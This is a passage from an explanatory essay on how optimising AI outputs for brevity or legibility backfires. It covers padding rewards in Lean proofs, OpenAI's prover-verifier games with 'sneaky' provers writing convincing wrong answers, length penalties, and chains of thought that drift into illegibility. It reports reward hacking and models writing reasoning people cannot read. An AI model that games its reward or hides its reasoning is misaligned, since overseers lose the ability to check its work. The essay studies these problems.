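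Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The authorities had treated the supply of cobras as fixed, and the breeders increased it. A developer who measures description length by counting symbols similarly treats the vocabulary as fixed and assumes that readers know the words. A system trained on the count can coin private shorthand, such as Stitch's `fn_42`, which shortens every text that uses it and means nothing to anyone else. This can happen without hostility if the system is rewarded for short text when the developer wanted clear text.

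### A reward that pays for padding

Suppose a developer wants short proofs made of named parts and chooses this reward:

reward = 5 × (named lemmas) − (tokens).

| Proof | Tokens | Lemmas | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear proof | 60 | 2 | 10 − 60 = −50 |
| The same with 4 wrappers | 72 | 6 | 30 − 72 = −42 |
| The same with 100 wrappers | 360 | 102 | 510 − 360 = 150 |

Each wrapper uses three tokens and earns five points, so the reward has no upper limit. Wrappers this short are realistic. In Lean, `alias b := a` gives an existing theorem a second name in four tokens, which would still leave a net gain of one point.

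An obvious fix is to require that the proof use every lemma at least twice. Assume that the clear proof's two lemmas meet this rule. If each wrapper has only one real use, the system has to add another, for example by writing `have := b`, which restates the result without using it. This adds three tokens per wrapper, so the padded proof now has 84 tokens and a reward of 30 − 84 = −54, which is lower than the clear proof's reward.

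But the system can satisfy the rule more easily. Suppose the clear proof cites the distributive law eight times. The system can define four new names for the law and cite each twice in place of the original. Every lemma now has two uses, the proof has 72 tokens, and the reward is −42 again. The reader has to work out that the four names mean the same thing.

The developer could go further and count only lemmas that make the whole text shorter. This excludes the new names, which never shorten it, but also every lemma used only once. The developer is then back to minimising length, which removes the signposts that human authors add on purpose along with the padding.

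Fu and colleagues call this sort of padding "fake modularity" and give it as a reason not to score proofs by their number of lemmas. Their scoring instructions penalise wrappers, unused lemmas, oversized lemmas, and broad tactics that hide the main idea. A language model does the scoring because there is no known formula for detecting a hidden main idea.

### Prover-verifier games

The best evidence about human readers comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of language models from the GPT-4 family trained on grade-school word problems. The researchers first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer.

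In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgments. People reliably judged solutions from the starting model, but they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained for correctness. The reward did not include length or structure, so leaving them out is not enough to keep text readable.

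Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to write solutions that the verifier scores highly. In a "helpful" role it earns points if they are also correct, and in a "sneaky" role if they are wrong.

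The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next training set, so a trick that works in one round is less likely to work in the next. By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. According to OpenAI, the game achieved half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone, and Kirchner and colleagues call the shortfall a "legibility tax".

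The verifier stands in for a reader, but it learned from correct answers rather than people's approval. In one version of the experiment, closer to the one that worries Kumar and Garrabrant, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues stopped each round once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, which generally took longer in later rounds as the verifier improved. A pilot study found no significant gain for human judges from this version, but the judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

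The verifier's size also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller than the prover, the prover produced degenerate text. When asked for a man's age, which was 45, it wrote a long passage promising to introduce useful concepts and notations, then concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the solutions were again hard to read.

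These results all come from one set of easy problems with known answers, and a 45-second judgment is a narrow test of comprehension. Kirchner and colleagues also suspected that the legibility tax was partly an artefact of requiring the same text to solve the problem and explain it.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model, the solver, to give correct answers, and then a second, the translator, to turn the solver's solutions into a form that a verifier could check. The translator kept the solver's answer and lost points if it wrote a convincing case for a wrong answer.

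| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in the 2024 game | 22.3% |

The tax almost vanished, although Kim and Lee note that their single prover may have done badly because it could not reason before writing its solution. The translated solutions generally became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. Their faithfulness check compares only final answers, so a translator could give a clean argument that the solver never used. Prose versions of Lean proofs have the same weakness.

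### Length penalties on written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Every token costs money, so developers have a strong incentive to shorten this text, and their efforts have become a large-scale test of what happens when models are optimised for brevity. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys the common methods, which include subtracting points for each token, training with a token budget, and cutting off any answer that exceeds a limit.

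An experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows how a simple length penalty can go wrong. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token. The table gives the results for a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on a benchmark of school word problems, and the average reward they imply.

| Training steps with the penalty | Correct | Average tokens | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 |
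| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.416 − 0.241 = 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 |

The model gave a third fewer correct answers while its reward rose by about 40%, because under the reward formula, saving 200 tokens adds as much reward as one correct answer.

Better training methods avoid much of this loss. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, attribute the lost accuracy to poor training methods rather than the penalty. They report that a simple cut-off and better training shortened outputs by over 70% and gave higher accuracy than earlier methods. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), which uses a penalty that is gentler on long answers, found that a model could still reach the correct answer after its reasoning shrank by 90%.

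If a model still answers correctly after its output shrinks by 90%, either most of the text was padding or the model now carries out steps without writing them down. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the shorter output helps the reader in the first and hurts them in the second.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tried to separate these cases by using weaker models as readers. They gave a small model longer and longer opening parts of a stronger model's reasoning and asked it to finish the problem each time. Reasoning scores well if it helps the small model throughout. A text that only says "the answer is 5" is as short as possible but shows no reasoning.

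One study tested 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. Two of the most concise models, Gemma-3-27B and Magistral-Small, ranked 8th and 12th in helpfulness to weaker models. The most helpful, Kimi-K2-Thinking, was among the wordiest. More accurate models also tended to be less helpful, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), and Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate. The helpfulness ranking changed little with the choice of weaker model. These readers were all language models, though, and a person might stop reading Kimi-K2-Thinking's thousands of tokens before they became helpful.

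Other work drops readability on purpose. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting a model's notes in several styles, from relaxed prose to an "ultra-telegraphic" record of fragments, symbols and semicolons. The telegraphic version is meant to keep every fact that bears on the next decision and omit prose that doesn't affect it. This is sensible for a system that has to act next, but it removes explanations, which matter to a reader because she isn't the one acting.

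*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tests BabelTele, a method that compresses a model's input into text that other models can use even if people can't read it. Compression worked well on question answering, but stronger compression often made the models write longer reasoning, which offset part of the reduction in length. This is probably because the models had to recover facts that the shorthand had made harder to find.

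Reasoning can also become unreadable without a length penalty. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. The accompanying post of the same name adds that DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1 and R1-Zero were trained, almost never did this, which suggests that their later training caused it. Models did much worse when they could use only the legible parts of their reasoning. But across many attempts at the same question, illegible reasoning was not linked to better or worse answers.

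The R1 result may be partly due to the test set-up. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the test with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 originally. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) nevertheless argues, from theory and experiments, that this kind of drift arises when developers reward models for correct answers to unfamiliar reasoning tasks.

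### Remedies

The most common proposal is to use several objectives at once. The padded proof shows the limits of this approach, because its reward already combined two measures and the system exploited how the reward traded one off against the other. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that multiple metrics follow similar dynamics to a single one. A second objective can help if it covers the specific failure of the first. The heartbeat experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests that computing effort would do this for slow proofs, but that is evidence about speed rather than readability. Of the combinations discussed here, only the prover-verifier game has evidence from human readers, and its second objective is a model of a reader.

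Capping the reward removes the incentive to go to extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why this should help with extremal Goodhart, since typical outputs are safe and optimising too hard leads away from them. If every valid proof of up to 40 tokens earned the same reward, the 37-token proof that states a, b and c would tie with the 11-token proof, and training would favour neither keeping the values nor deleting them. In the padding example, rewarding at most three lemmas would make one wrapper worthwhile (15 − 63 = −48) but not two (15 − 66 = −51).

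Liu and colleagues' results are good evidence that a cap can preserve accuracy, but nobody seems to have tested whether capped text is easier to read. A sensible cap, like a limit on working memory, also has to be based on tests on people, so it relies on a very small model of the reader.

Restricting proofs to a fixed public library prevents private shorthand. If a proof may cite only a particular version of Mathlib, the system can't add four names for the distributive law or define its own `fn_42`. Training can't change the library or the assumptions about readers built into it. However, the system also can't introduce useful lemmas unless people review and admit them. The restriction doesn't prevent unexplained automation either, because `simp` and `nlinarith` are already public.

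This remedy suits formal proofs better than prose. Lean fixes the meaning of `mul_add`, but a model can use ordinary words in new senses, and *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* cites earlier experiments in which word meanings shifted during training. Kirchner and colleagues lightly penalized drift from the starting model's way of writing, but the writing of the model trained for correctness still became unintelligible. A heavier penalty might have worked, but it would in effect be a model of how people write.

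Guiding the process means telling a system how to rewrite a text without scoring the result during the work. Proof-Refactor does this for Lean, though its evidence comes mostly from a language model's ratings. Its language models bring in a model of human taste, but the procedure doesn't train them to score well with a judge. If a developer later trained the system on the judge's ratings, that pressure would return. Kim and Lee also change the process by separating solving from explaining, though they still train each part on a score.

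The most cautious option is to use the measures only to describe outputs, as Aryal does when comparing libraries. If nobody selects texts by their redundancy, a change in redundancy is still evidence about how people or machines wrote them. This follows from the definition of a Goodhart effect. Using the measures this way requires no reader model, but it doesn't improve any text by itself, and no experiment covered here compares it with training on the same measure. The measurements also have to be reliable, and R1's two illegibility scores show how much a measurement can depend on the set-up.

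The distinction between describing systems with a measure and training on it is not sharp, because developers act on what they measure. A developer who uses redundancy to choose between ten finished systems is already optimizing for it to some degree. But ten candidates offer far fewer chances to exploit the measure than the roughly 580,000 rewrites that ProofOptimizer generated in a single round of training.
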